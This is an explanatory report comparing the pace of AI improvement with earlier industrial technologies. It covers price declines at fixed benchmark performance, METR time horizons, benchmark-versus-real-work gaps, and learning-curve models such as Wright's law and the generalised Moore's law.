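# Why AI improves faster than earlier industrial technology: learning curves, feedback and the consequences for governance

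## What does it mean to say that AI improves faster than earlier technology?

Most technologies become cheaper and better as firms keep making them, though at very different speeds. The price of a given level of artificial intelligence (AI) performance has been falling faster than the price of cars, aircraft, electricity, batteries or computer hardware. AI here mainly means software that answers questions and writes text and computer code. The reasons for its faster improvement matter for forecasting and for governments, whose laws and inspection systems usually take years to change.

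### A car part and a chat model

When a car maker in the United States finds a safety defect, it reports it to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and has 60 days to notify owners by first-class mail. If the fix is a new part, suppliers have to make it in quantity, and most owners then have to drive to a dealer. Adding capacity to make a replacement part can take months, and by late September 2026 Ford had issued 75 recalls that year, covering about 14 million vehicles, according to Kalmowitz (2026) in *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs*.

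NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that 61% of the vehicles major manufacturers recalled between 2010 and 2022 had received the remedy by the fifth quarter of the recall. The share was roughly 80% when owners heard of an available remedy within 60 days of the manufacturer's report, and roughly 50% when it took a year. The recall of Takata air bags, which grew to 67 million air bags from 19 manufacturers, left cars unrepaired despite an exceptional effort in which manufacturers contacted owners at least monthly and offered loan cars and mobile repair. *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, put the completion rate at almost 80%.

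OpenAI can change the model behind its chat service, ChatGPT, without users having to collect or install anything. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that a model called GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default that week for everyone on the Free and Go plans. ChatGPT had a billion weekly users across all its plans. The change was partly meant to reduce factual errors. In OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one such error were about 62% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) identifies as the outgoing model. According to the technology site 9to5Mac, OpenAI had introduced the new model family's flagship in June and made the family widely available in July. By 24 November, the company had set a retirement date for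 GPT-5.6.

Both periods are measured from when the fix is ready, so the comparison covers only distribution and leaves out the months engineers spend designing a part or building a model. A fuller measure is *cycle time*, the time from observing a fault or opportunity to having the revised product in use. A sound air bag also removes a known defect, whereas a new model makes some errors less often and may be worse in other ways. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that some users called GPT-6.2 inferior when it began to replace GPT-5.6.

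A car's software can change in days while its air bags cannot, so cars don't fit neatly on the slow side of a comparison with AI. In September 2022, Tesla handled a recall over its window software by sending cars an over-the-air update, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, objected to calling such a fix a "recall" (Fortune, 2022). NHTSA officials told GAO that they were seeing a growing number of recalls fixed this way.

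### How developers make and run an AI model

A *model* of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large mathematical function. It takes text, split into short fragments called tokens, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probabilities the function returns for a given text depend on its *weights*, often billions of numbers stored in a file.

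*Training* sets the model's weights, which start out random. The training software takes a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then adjusts all the weights a little and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. In *post-training*, developers adjust the same weights further, using examples of good answers, people's ratings of competing answers, or automatic scoring, such as a program that checks whether code works. Developers can return to this stage without repeating the main training run, so it suits quick corrections.

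Running a finished model is called *inference*. The weights no longer change, but every token takes computation, which the company pays for. A chat service runs inference in data centres, so the company can replace the model by loading a different file onto its own machines, without users doing anything. When GPT-6 arrived, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users who had selected "Latest" moved to it automatically, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on that model.

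*Compute* is the amount of calculation that training or inference uses. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference with each use, so a model can be expensive to train but cheap to run. *Algorithmic progress* refers to improvements that let a system reach the same performance with less compute.

Researchers compare models using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. MATH 500, for example, consists of 500 competition mathematics problems. With a benchmark, researchers can compare systems released years apart, but it covers only the abilities its tasks require, and a developer can train a model specifically to do well on it.

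### What "pace" can mean

People who say AI is improving fast may mean that the best system can now do things no system could do last year. This improvement at the frontier attracts the most attention, but it is hard to compare with progress in other industries, because nobody knows how to equate a higher score on a mathematics test with a gain in a car's fuel economy.

*Price at fixed performance* avoids much of that difficulty. An analyst picks a benchmark score, finds the lowest price at which any available system reaches it, and repeats the search later. The result is in dollars, like the price of a battery or a unit of electricity. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what language models cost to run, uses this method and also examines how performance changes with price.

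Such figures need care because a price may be well above or below the supplier's cost. The price of a token also differs from the price of a solved problem, since a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them or fail more often. One measure, cost-of-pass, accounts for this by dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs two cents and works half the time, a correct answer costs four cents on average.

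Frontier improvement and falling prices are linked because the abilities of today's frontier models later become cheap. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, found that the best open models (those whose weights anyone may download) able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Still, either trend can continue without the other. For example, existing abilities could keep getting cheaper even if the frontier didn't advance for a year.

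*Adoption*, the spread of a technology into actual use, is different from improvement. ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, but that number is little evidence of how fast its models improve. In August 2026, OpenAI removed the limit on text chats for free users, which could raise usage without any change to the models. A system may also improve for years before hospitals or factories adopt it.

### Reading a rate

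Analysts state rates of change as a factor per year, a percentage per year, or a doubling time (for a falling price, a halving time). Each can be worked out from the others. If a price falls by a factor *f* every year, then:

- percentage fall per year = 100 × (1 − 1/*f*)
- halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *f*, where ln is the natural logarithm

*The Price of Progress* cites an estimate by Erol and colleagues (2025) that the cost-of-pass on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, fell by a factor of 3.23 per year. At that rate, the cost falls by 69% a year and halves about every seven months.

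To go the other way, suppose a product gets 20% cheaper each year. After a year its price is 0.8 times the old one, so the factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the price halves in a little over three years.

| Factor per year | Fall per year | Halving time | Price after two years of something that cost $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 37 months | $64 |
| 2 | 50% | 12 months | $25 |
| 3.23 | 69% | 7 months | $9.58 |
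| 10 | 90% | 3.6 months | $1 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.2 months | a hundredth of a cent |

Percentages make fast price declines look more alike than they are. If two prices start equal and one falls by 90% in a year while the other falls by 99.9%, the first ends up 100 times as high as the second. This matters for AI because one published range for the yearly fall in token prices at equal performance runs from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, which is the same as 90% to 99.9%.

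For something that grows, the doubling time follows the same formula, but the yearly percentage increase is 100 × (*f* − 1), so fourfold growth is a rise of 300% a year. A yearly growth factor can also be calculated from values at two points in time. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had raised its spending on compute from $433 million in 2023 to an annualised figure of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is a 92-fold increase over about 3.1 years. Raising 92 to the power 1/3.1 gives 4.3, which is near Epoch AI's figure of fourfold growth a year.

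Any two measurements give a rate of improvement, even if the whole change came in a single jump. An annual rate calculated from a few months of data may not hold for a year.

### Two explanations and a rival

One explanation for AI's pace is that it accumulates experience faster than older industries did, and perhaps gains more from that experience. A *learning curve* relates a technology's unit cost or performance to the experience accumulated in making it. In the best-known form, Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. An aircraft factory gains experience one aircraft at a time, while a chat service can record millions of conversations in a day. It is unclear what to count as experience for AI, since conversations served, models trained and compute used would all give different curves.

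If experience drives the pace of improvement, AI should look much less unusual when its price is plotted against accumulated experience instead of calendar years. If the experience that matters is use, a developer with many users should improve its models faster than an equally funded competitor with few. If models improved just as quickly whether or not anyone had used their predecessors, that would be evidence against the idea that use drives improvement.

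The other explanation is shorter cycle time. A team that can find a fault, revise the product, test it and release it in two weeks can do so 26 times a year, and each attempt can build on the last, whereas a manufacturer that must order new tooling may get one attempt in two years. *Design coupling*, the extent to which changing one part forces changes in others, can lengthen the cycle.

Car makers offer a useful test because the same firm revises both software and physical parts. If cycle time explains the speed of improvement, the software should improve faster for similar spending. AI should also improve faster at tasks that a program can check in seconds than at tasks whose results take months to appear. Frequent releases with no gain from one to the next would count against the explanation. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by 2030 the physical side of scientific research will have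 advanced proportionally less than the digital side. That would fit the cycle-time explanation, but it is a forecast, and greater investment in digital work could produce the same result.

The last possibility, which competes with both explanations, is that AI improves quickly because it receives more money, people and compute than other technologies. Epoch AI calls the growth of compute "the key to AI progress", though it also considers algorithms and data important. On this view, neither the nature of software nor accumulated experience explains the speed, and batteries would have improved as fast with a budget that quadrupled every year. Improvement per dollar or per researcher should then be similar to that in other industries, and AI progress should slow soon after budgets stop growing. If small teams on flat budgets kept cutting the price of a fixed level of performance, that would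 be evidence against this explanation.

These ideas are hard to test because the causes they propose reinforce one another. Money pays for more experiments at once, which shortens the cycle. Better models attract users, who supply experience and revenue, and the revenue buys more compute. A chart of AI prices against any one of these quantities would therefore slope in the expected direction, even if another was causing prices to change. Cases in which one changes while the others stay roughly constant are better evidence, such as a well-funded laboratory working on a problem where every test takes a year, or a developer with plenty of compute and hardly any users.

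## Is AI improving faster, and by how much?

Measured by the price of a given level of performance, AI is improving faster than the four older technologies Epoch AI compared it with. The lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score has recently fallen by about 92% a year, compared with roughly 13% for lithium batteries. Other ways of tracking AI prices show slower declines, including one of about 40% a year, and benchmark scores may poorly reflect how well AI does useful work.

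### The cheapest way to reach a score

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a price study by Epoch AI. The study tracked how the price of a fixed level of performance changed over the last three years on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. It measured price per question, not per token.

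One example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI released a *reasoning model*, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers and so uses extra tokens. It scored 75% at an average of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop in price.

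Across the benchmarks, the price fell by 47% a quarter, which compounds to the study's headline figure of a 13-fold fall a year. Prices fell more slowly on games (7- to 10-fold a year) and faster on mathematics (16- to 19-fold). Roodman and Bye write that the decline has lasted five years, but their evidence for the period before 2023 is coarser. That earlier evidence starts in November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

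The price in the GPQA example fell 725-fold in 18 months, or about 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the 13-fold average. Timing probably explains most of the difference. When a model first reaches a score, the price of that score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology push the price down. The average therefore depends on the mix of newly reached and older scores in the data, and a study with more older scores would find a slower decline.

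### What "18 times faster" means

According to Roodman and Bye, the price of AI performance has fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of compute, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries, and 54 times faster than that of electricity in the century up to 1973. Their summary doesn't define "faster", and two obvious readings fail. If they were comparing the factors by which prices fall each year, AI's factor of 13 would give batteries a factor of 13/18, or 0.72, meaning batteries were getting more expensive. If they were comparing yearly percentage declines, AI's 92% would mean compute was getting 92/6, or about 15%, cheaper a year. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which makes a fixed amount of performance 33% cheaper each year.

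The multiples make sense as ratios of logarithmic rates. If a price falls by a factor *f* each year, its logarithmic rate is ln *f*, and a price with twice the rate halves twice as often. AI's price falls by a factor of 13 a year, so its rate is ln 13, or about 2.56. A sixth of that is 0.43, which means the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.53, or 35%, a year. That is close to the chip figure. The same steps convert the other comparisons, but only approximately, because Roodman and Bye rounded the multiples.

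| Technology | AI's price falls faster by | Factor per year | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | – | 13 | 92% | 3.2 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 times | 1.9 | 47% | 13 months |
| Compute | 6 times | 1.5 | 35% | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 18 times | 1.15 | 13% | 4.9 years |
| Electricity, century to 1973 | 54 times | 1.05 | 5% | 15 years |

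The gap is larger than "18 times faster" suggests. A battery takes nearly five years to halve in price. In that time, a price that falls 13-fold a year halves 18 times, to about one 260,000th of its starting point.

However, the electricity figure is an average over a century of good and bad decades, while the AI figure covers about three years of a young industry. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full study, goes further than these averages and claims that AI's price has fallen faster than the price of electricity, compute, batteries or DNA sequencing ever did. Since any technology's best single year will beat the average of its best decade, this comparison depends on the length of the period chosen.

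Even in the slow phase of the AI decline, the price of a two-year-old score falls 4.7-fold a year. On the logarithmic measure, that is more than twice as fast as the price of DNA sequencing and about 11 times as fast as the price of batteries, so the steep early drop doesn't account for the whole gap. The decline may keep slowing as scores age further. There is no price history for a 20-year-old AI ability, whereas battery makers have decades of prices for storing the same unit of energy.

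### A regression on benchmark prices

*The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, arrives at a smaller figure of 5- to 10-fold a year. The researchers recovered old token prices from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025 and took the cheapest provider of each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark, which gave the cost of running the whole test. Then they fitted this equation:

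log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain. If time is in years and the logarithm is natural, the coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price for models with the same score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

The main estimates include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. On GPQA Diamond the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On practice papers for the AIME mathematics competition it fell 11.7-fold, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it was based on 13 data points and its interval included the possibility of no fall.

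When every model is included, the declines shrink to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and 7.0-fold on AIME. The researchers attribute this to many developers pursuing other goals, such as speed, rather than a cheap benchmark score. Selection may also raise the main estimates, because they include a new model only if it improves on its predecessors in some way.

Next, the researchers tried to separate the causes of the price decline. Anyone with suitable hardware can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay near the cost of running it, and shrinking profit margins should explain little of any decline. Among open models, the price fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Hardware was getting 30% cheaper a year. After adjusting for that, the researchers attribute the remaining fall of about 3-fold a year to algorithmic progress, including better training data. The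 figure depends on the choice of models, though. When all open models are included, the hardware-adjusted estimate on GPQA Diamond is 0.85, which would mean that efficiency got slightly worse, but the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.7, so it also allows for improvement.

The price also fell faster for better models. It fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. This agrees with the Epoch study, where the price premium shrinks fastest for newly achieved scores.

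The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Epoch's estimate of 16- to 19-fold for mathematics lies within the confidence interval in *The Price of Progress*. Epoch's data start earlier and run into 2026, so they include GPT-5.6 Luna. They cover games but apparently not software engineering. Epoch also followed the cheapest route to each score, while *The Price of Progress* used a regression to fit an average trend to a larger group of models. Earlier work by Epoch AI found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year. That work tracked the price per token, which understates the cost of using a reasoning model, and its steepest declines came from a single year.

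### Prices across the whole market

Both studies look at the cheapest models on the market. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index covering all the models on sale, as a statistical office would to measure how fast AI was getting cheaper. He estimated a single capability score for each of 782 models from thousands of benchmark scores, then used a regression to find how the listed price per token changed at a given capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. At that rate, AI would be getting cheaper only slightly faster than compute and more slowly than DNA sequencing.

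An index that followed each existing model's own price fell by just 7% a year, and the rest of the decline came from new models that offered more capability for similar money. Half of the total change occurred in February and September 2025. The models added in February included DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and those added in September included two small versions of GPT-5. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall.

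Several things could explain why this index shows a slower decline than Epoch's figure. It gives an expensive model that few people buy the same weight as a popular one. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, Zhu found a 7-fold decline without weighting by usage and a decline of more than 20-fold with it. His main window also closes in July 2026, the month GPT-5.6 Luna became widely available. He also measured prices per token, not per completed task. When he tried to measure the price per task, his data did not establish any decline, but they covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier and could not test Epoch's result.

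*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a similar regression but gives more weight to heavily used models and adjusts for speed and other features. It finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 70% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. Over the same period, the average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17% a year. The two figures are compatible because the average is not adjusted for quality, and customers took much of the improvement as better models instead of lower prices.

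| Measure of AI prices | Factor per year | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, score just reached | 75 | 99% |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13 | 92% |
| *The Price of Progress*, mathematics | 11.7 | 91% |
| *The Price of Progress*, science questions | 5.3 | 81% |
| Roodman and Bye, score reached two years ago | 4.7 | 79% |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.3 | 70% |
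| Zhu, all models on sale | 1.7 | 40% |

All of these are faster than the figures for batteries and electricity. Whether AI is improving faster than compute and DNA sequencing depends on the measure. The large multiples apply only to a customer who wants a fixed level of performance and always switches to the cheapest supplier.

### Subsidies and the price of the best model

AI companies have been losing money, and investors have covered the losses. In a comment on Roodman and Bye, Nils Lehr argued that falling prices may partly reflect this support, and that the curve would be much flatter if it included the losses. A steady subsidy would lower prices without changing how fast they fall, so the objection applies to the rate of decline only if the subsidy has been growing.

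If a company's price falls 13-fold a year, it falls 169-fold in two years. Suppose the company charged its full cost at the start of those two years and half its cost at the end. Its cost would still have fallen about 85-fold, or 9-fold a year. For its cost to have fallen only as fast as that of batteries, the company would have to be charging less than 1% of its cost by the end. Open-weight models are further evidence against a large effect from below-cost pricing, because many of the firms that host them compete on price and have no model of their own to promote. Prices for these models still fell more than 4-fold a year in the main estimates of *The Price of Progress*.

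The cost of using the best available model, however, has risen. On the three benchmarks in *The Price of Progress*, the price of running the record-holding model rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. That range is rough because it is based on only five to seven record-holders per benchmark. The price rose because better scores required much more computation. If the price of inference falls 10-fold but the next gain takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning puzzles.

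This is consistent with the fall in price at fixed performance. Battery prices are measured per unit of stored energy, so the comparable measure for AI is the price of reaching a fixed score. But a company that always wants the best model will not see its bill fall by 92% a year, and may see it rise.

### Progress at the frontier

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which helps when models outgrow individual tests. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen at a roughly constant rate of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning.

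The comparison with 6 points suggests that reasoning models more than doubled the pace, though nobody can convert index points into a price. Part of that gain came from spending more on each answer. In *The Price of Progress*, scores on GPQA Diamond improved at about half the rate when the regression held the cost of running the test fixed. Holding cost fixed made much less difference for mathematics and software engineering.

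METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks that people have also done and measures each task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest time horizon on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. This is closer to the recent pace than to the long-run pace.

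Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the record would rise from about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5, to about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and its figures for how long those take humans were often guesses.

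A tenfold increase in task length is harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress would have looked faster than it was while models' time horizons were rising through the 2-to-30-minute range.

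### Benchmarks and real work

Most benchmarks consist of tasks with answers that a program can check. Developers can train models most easily on such tasks because the scoring is automatic, so models may improve faster on them than on other tasks. Some test questions may also have leaked into training data. Zhu was able to test nine benchmarks for leakage, and six showed a pattern consistent with it. When he removed those six, the ranking of models barely changed, but his estimates of the price decline fell, by more than half in one version.

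*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its suite in November 2026. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks with checkable answers, the exponential trend continued.

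Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons implied by METR's benchmark with data OpenAI and Google had published on how well their models did on work inside the two companies. He used an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%, and estimated the benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, he estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

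Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. The conversion does add uncertainty, but only a very large error would remove a 33-fold gap. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic has published less of this kind of data and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

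The remaining objection is that some of the internal tasks were impossible. Benchmark designers normally remove tasks that nobody can do, but employees may still request them. If a quarter of their requests at every length were impossible, a perfect model would succeed 75% of the time and never meet an 80% standard, even on one-minute tasks. A modest share of impossible requests could therefore make the internal horizon much shorter without any weakness in the model.

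Models could always be 33 times worse at real work than at benchmarks and still be improving equally fast at both. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is the more important part of his case, but the evidence covers four months at one company, and staff may give a model harder tasks as it improves.

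Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own research (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met the standard it expects of employees. Leading the benchmarks therefore doesn't guarantee that a model meets an employer's standard. A research group's standard for employees is high, however, and Epoch ran the test only once, so the results don't show how fast models are improving.

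The gap affects prices too. A commenter on Roodman and Bye, using the name Mira, pointed out that finished work also requires retries, software to check the output and a person to approve the result. Suppose a model charges $1 for a task and an employee spends $5 worth of time checking it. If the model's price falls 100-fold, the total falls from $6 to $5.01, or about a sixth. Reducing the total much further would require a model reliable enough for the employee to check less.

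## What is a learning curve, and does experience cause improvement?

On most learning curves, costs fall as experience grows. That alone doesn't show that experience lowers costs, because cheaper products also sell in larger numbers, which adds to experience, and many technologies get cheaper over time for other reasons. The best evidence on cause comes from American arms production in the Second World War, where growing experience accounted for about two-fifths to two-thirds of the average fall in cost.

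### Wright's aircraft

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage, about 20%, each time the cumulative number built doubles. His claim was narrower than what people now call Wright's law. It concerned a given model of aircraft in a given plant, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020). Workers and managers were getting better at making the same aircraft, and the curve didn't measure the effect of replacing it with a better design.

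Later researchers extended the curve to whole industries, over periods when the product changed. A transistor inside a modern chip, for example, performs very differently from the separate component that manufacturers once sold. An industry-wide curve therefore combines gains from practice on one design with gains from redesign. AI developers improve mainly by releasing new or retrained models, so only this broader version of the curve could apply to them.

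In symbols, Wright's law is:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here *x* is the number of units made so far, *B* is the cost of the first one, and *w* sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−w)

An exponent of 0.322 gives a learning rate of 20%. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the hundredth about 23,000. After the first aircraft, the factory can double its cumulative output by building one more, but after the thousandth it has to build another thousand. The yearly improvement therefore shrinks if annual output is constant. In its eleventh year, such a factory adds only 10% to its cumulative output, and the labour needed per aircraft falls by about 3%.

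*An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a review of the method's later development, explains that Wright's hypothesis was strictly about the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far, not the cost of the latest one. Over a long run the two curves have the same slope. If the latest unit costs B × x^(−w), the average approaches that amount divided by 1 − w, or about 1.5 times the latest unit's cost at a 20% learning rate. Someone who confuses the two will therefore misjudge the current cost but get the learning rate about right.

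### Experience or time?

The generalised Moore's law makes no mention of experience. It holds that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, whatever the output:

cost = C × e^(−mt)

Here *t* is time in years, *C* is the cost at the start and *m* is the yearly rate of decline. The two laws have different implications for policy. If Wright's law describes a real cause, a government can make solar panels cheaper sooner by buying more of them, but if only time matters, the extra purchases don't affect the cost.

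In most historical records, though, the laws are almost impossible to tell apart, for a reason that Devendra Sahal gave in 1979. Suppose experience grows exponentially, so that x = A × e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives:

cost = B × (A × e^(gt))^(−w) = (B × A^(−w)) × e^(−wgt)

The part in the first brackets is a constant, so cost falls exponentially with time at the rate *m* = *w* × *g*, which is the generalised Moore's law. Any product whose experience grows exponentially will therefore appear to follow both laws.

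Both *g* and *m* are logarithmic rates, so *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. With a 20% learning rate, *w* is 0.322. If experience grows by 10% a year, *g* is ln 1.1, or 0.095, and *m* is 0.031, so cost falls by about 3% a year. If experience grows by a factor of 3.4 each year, *g* is 1.22 and *m* is 0.39, so cost falls by about 33% a year. Each doubling of experience cuts cost by 20% in both cases, but doublings happen almost 13 times as often in the second.

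A technology can therefore improve quickly because each doubling brings a large gain, because doublings happen often, or both. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated these quantities for 51 products. The table shows some of the results, converted into percentages.

| Product | Growth in experience per year | Learning rate | Fall in cost per year |
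|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 89% | 38% | 36% |
| Solar panels | 37% | 23% | 11% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| Beer | 16% | 15% | 4% |
| Milk | 0.7% | 83% | 2% |

Transistors and memory chips had both advantages. Manufacturers of solar panels and wind turbines gained experience at similar rates, but solar panel costs fell about three times as fast as wind turbine costs.

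The figure for milk shows how misleading a learning rate can be. Milk production barely grew, so even a 2% yearly improvement, measured for milk by performance instead of cost, implies a very large gain per doubling. Dairy farming probably improved for reasons unrelated to the amount of milk already produced, rather than because farmers learned twice as much from experience as chip makers did. The estimate also depends on how much milk farmers produced before the data begin, which the researchers had to infer.

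### Forecasting with the two laws

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared how well the laws would have predicted costs. They collected yearly costs and output for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, aircraft and transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data for each.

The researchers began with six laws and tested them by *hindcasting*. They took a past year, fitted each law using only the data available by then, and forecast the cost in every later year on record. They compared these forecasts with the actual costs and repeated the exercise from other starting years.

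| Law | What cost depends on | Forecasting performance |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall, by a small margin |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the year before | Similar to Wright |
| Generalised Moore | Time | Slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | The current year's production | Worse in the short term |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current and past production | Worse far ahead |
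| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Poor, so the researchers dropped it |

Wright's law made the best forecasts, but its margin over Moore's law was at the edge of statistical significance. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws, so a forecaster would have gained little from picking the best law.

Goddard's law attributes falling costs to economies of scale. Its short-term forecasts were weaker than those of the other models, which suggests that past production helps predict costs in a way that current production doesn't. This is some evidence for learning, but Goddard's law did nearly as well as the other models, so scale probably matters too. The Nordhaus model, which includes both time and experience, fitted past data well but made large forecasting errors. When time and experience rise together, a regression can split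 the effect between them almost arbitrarily.

The forecasts were useful, but on the fitted error curves a typical one was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. Nagy and colleagues also checked Sahal's explanation by measuring *w*, *m* and *g* separately for each technology. The values of *w* were close to *m*/*g*, as expected if production grew roughly exponentially. The researchers couldn't separate the laws because their database had too few technologies whose production didn't grow that way.

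Lafond and colleagues worked out how large the errors should be. In the simplest version of their model, where experience grows steadily, the expected squared error of a forecast of log cost is:

σ² × (τ + τ²/n)

σ is the size of the random yearly changes in log cost, τ is the number of years ahead, and *n* is the number of past yearly changes in the data. The first term comes from future shocks, which add up. The second comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. If σ is 0.15, about the figure for solar panels, a ten-year forecast has a standard error equivalent to a factor of about 2.3 when it is based on five yearly changes, and about 1.7 when it is based on forty. Price records for AI cover only a few years, so forecasts based on them have the larger errors that come with short records.

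In hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, the two laws' forecasts again had similar errors, usually in the same direction, and Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. The comparison also favoured Wright's law, because the researchers based its forecasts on the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. An earlier study by Stephan Alberth found that experience predicted costs much better than time did, so the similar results here may depend partly on the method and the products chosen.

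Experience tracks time so closely because it is a running total, in which good and bad years average out. If output grows by about 10% a year on average, but growth in a given year typically differs from that by 20 percentage points, the growth of experience typically differs from its own average by only 4 or 5 points. A recession that is obvious in a factory's yearly output may be barely visible in its cumulative production.

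### Does a close fit show that experience lowers costs?

Economists were asking what causes technological progress long before these forecasting tests. In the 1950s, Robert Solow and others showed that machines and other capital couldn't by themselves explain economic growth. Geanakoplos writes in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that they accounted for the rest by treating technological progress as a function of time, much as Moore's law does. Kenneth Arrow objected in 1962 that such trend projections were "basically a confession of ignorance", and that governments can't use time as an instrument of policy. He proposed that progress comes from experience, which he measured by cumulative investment.

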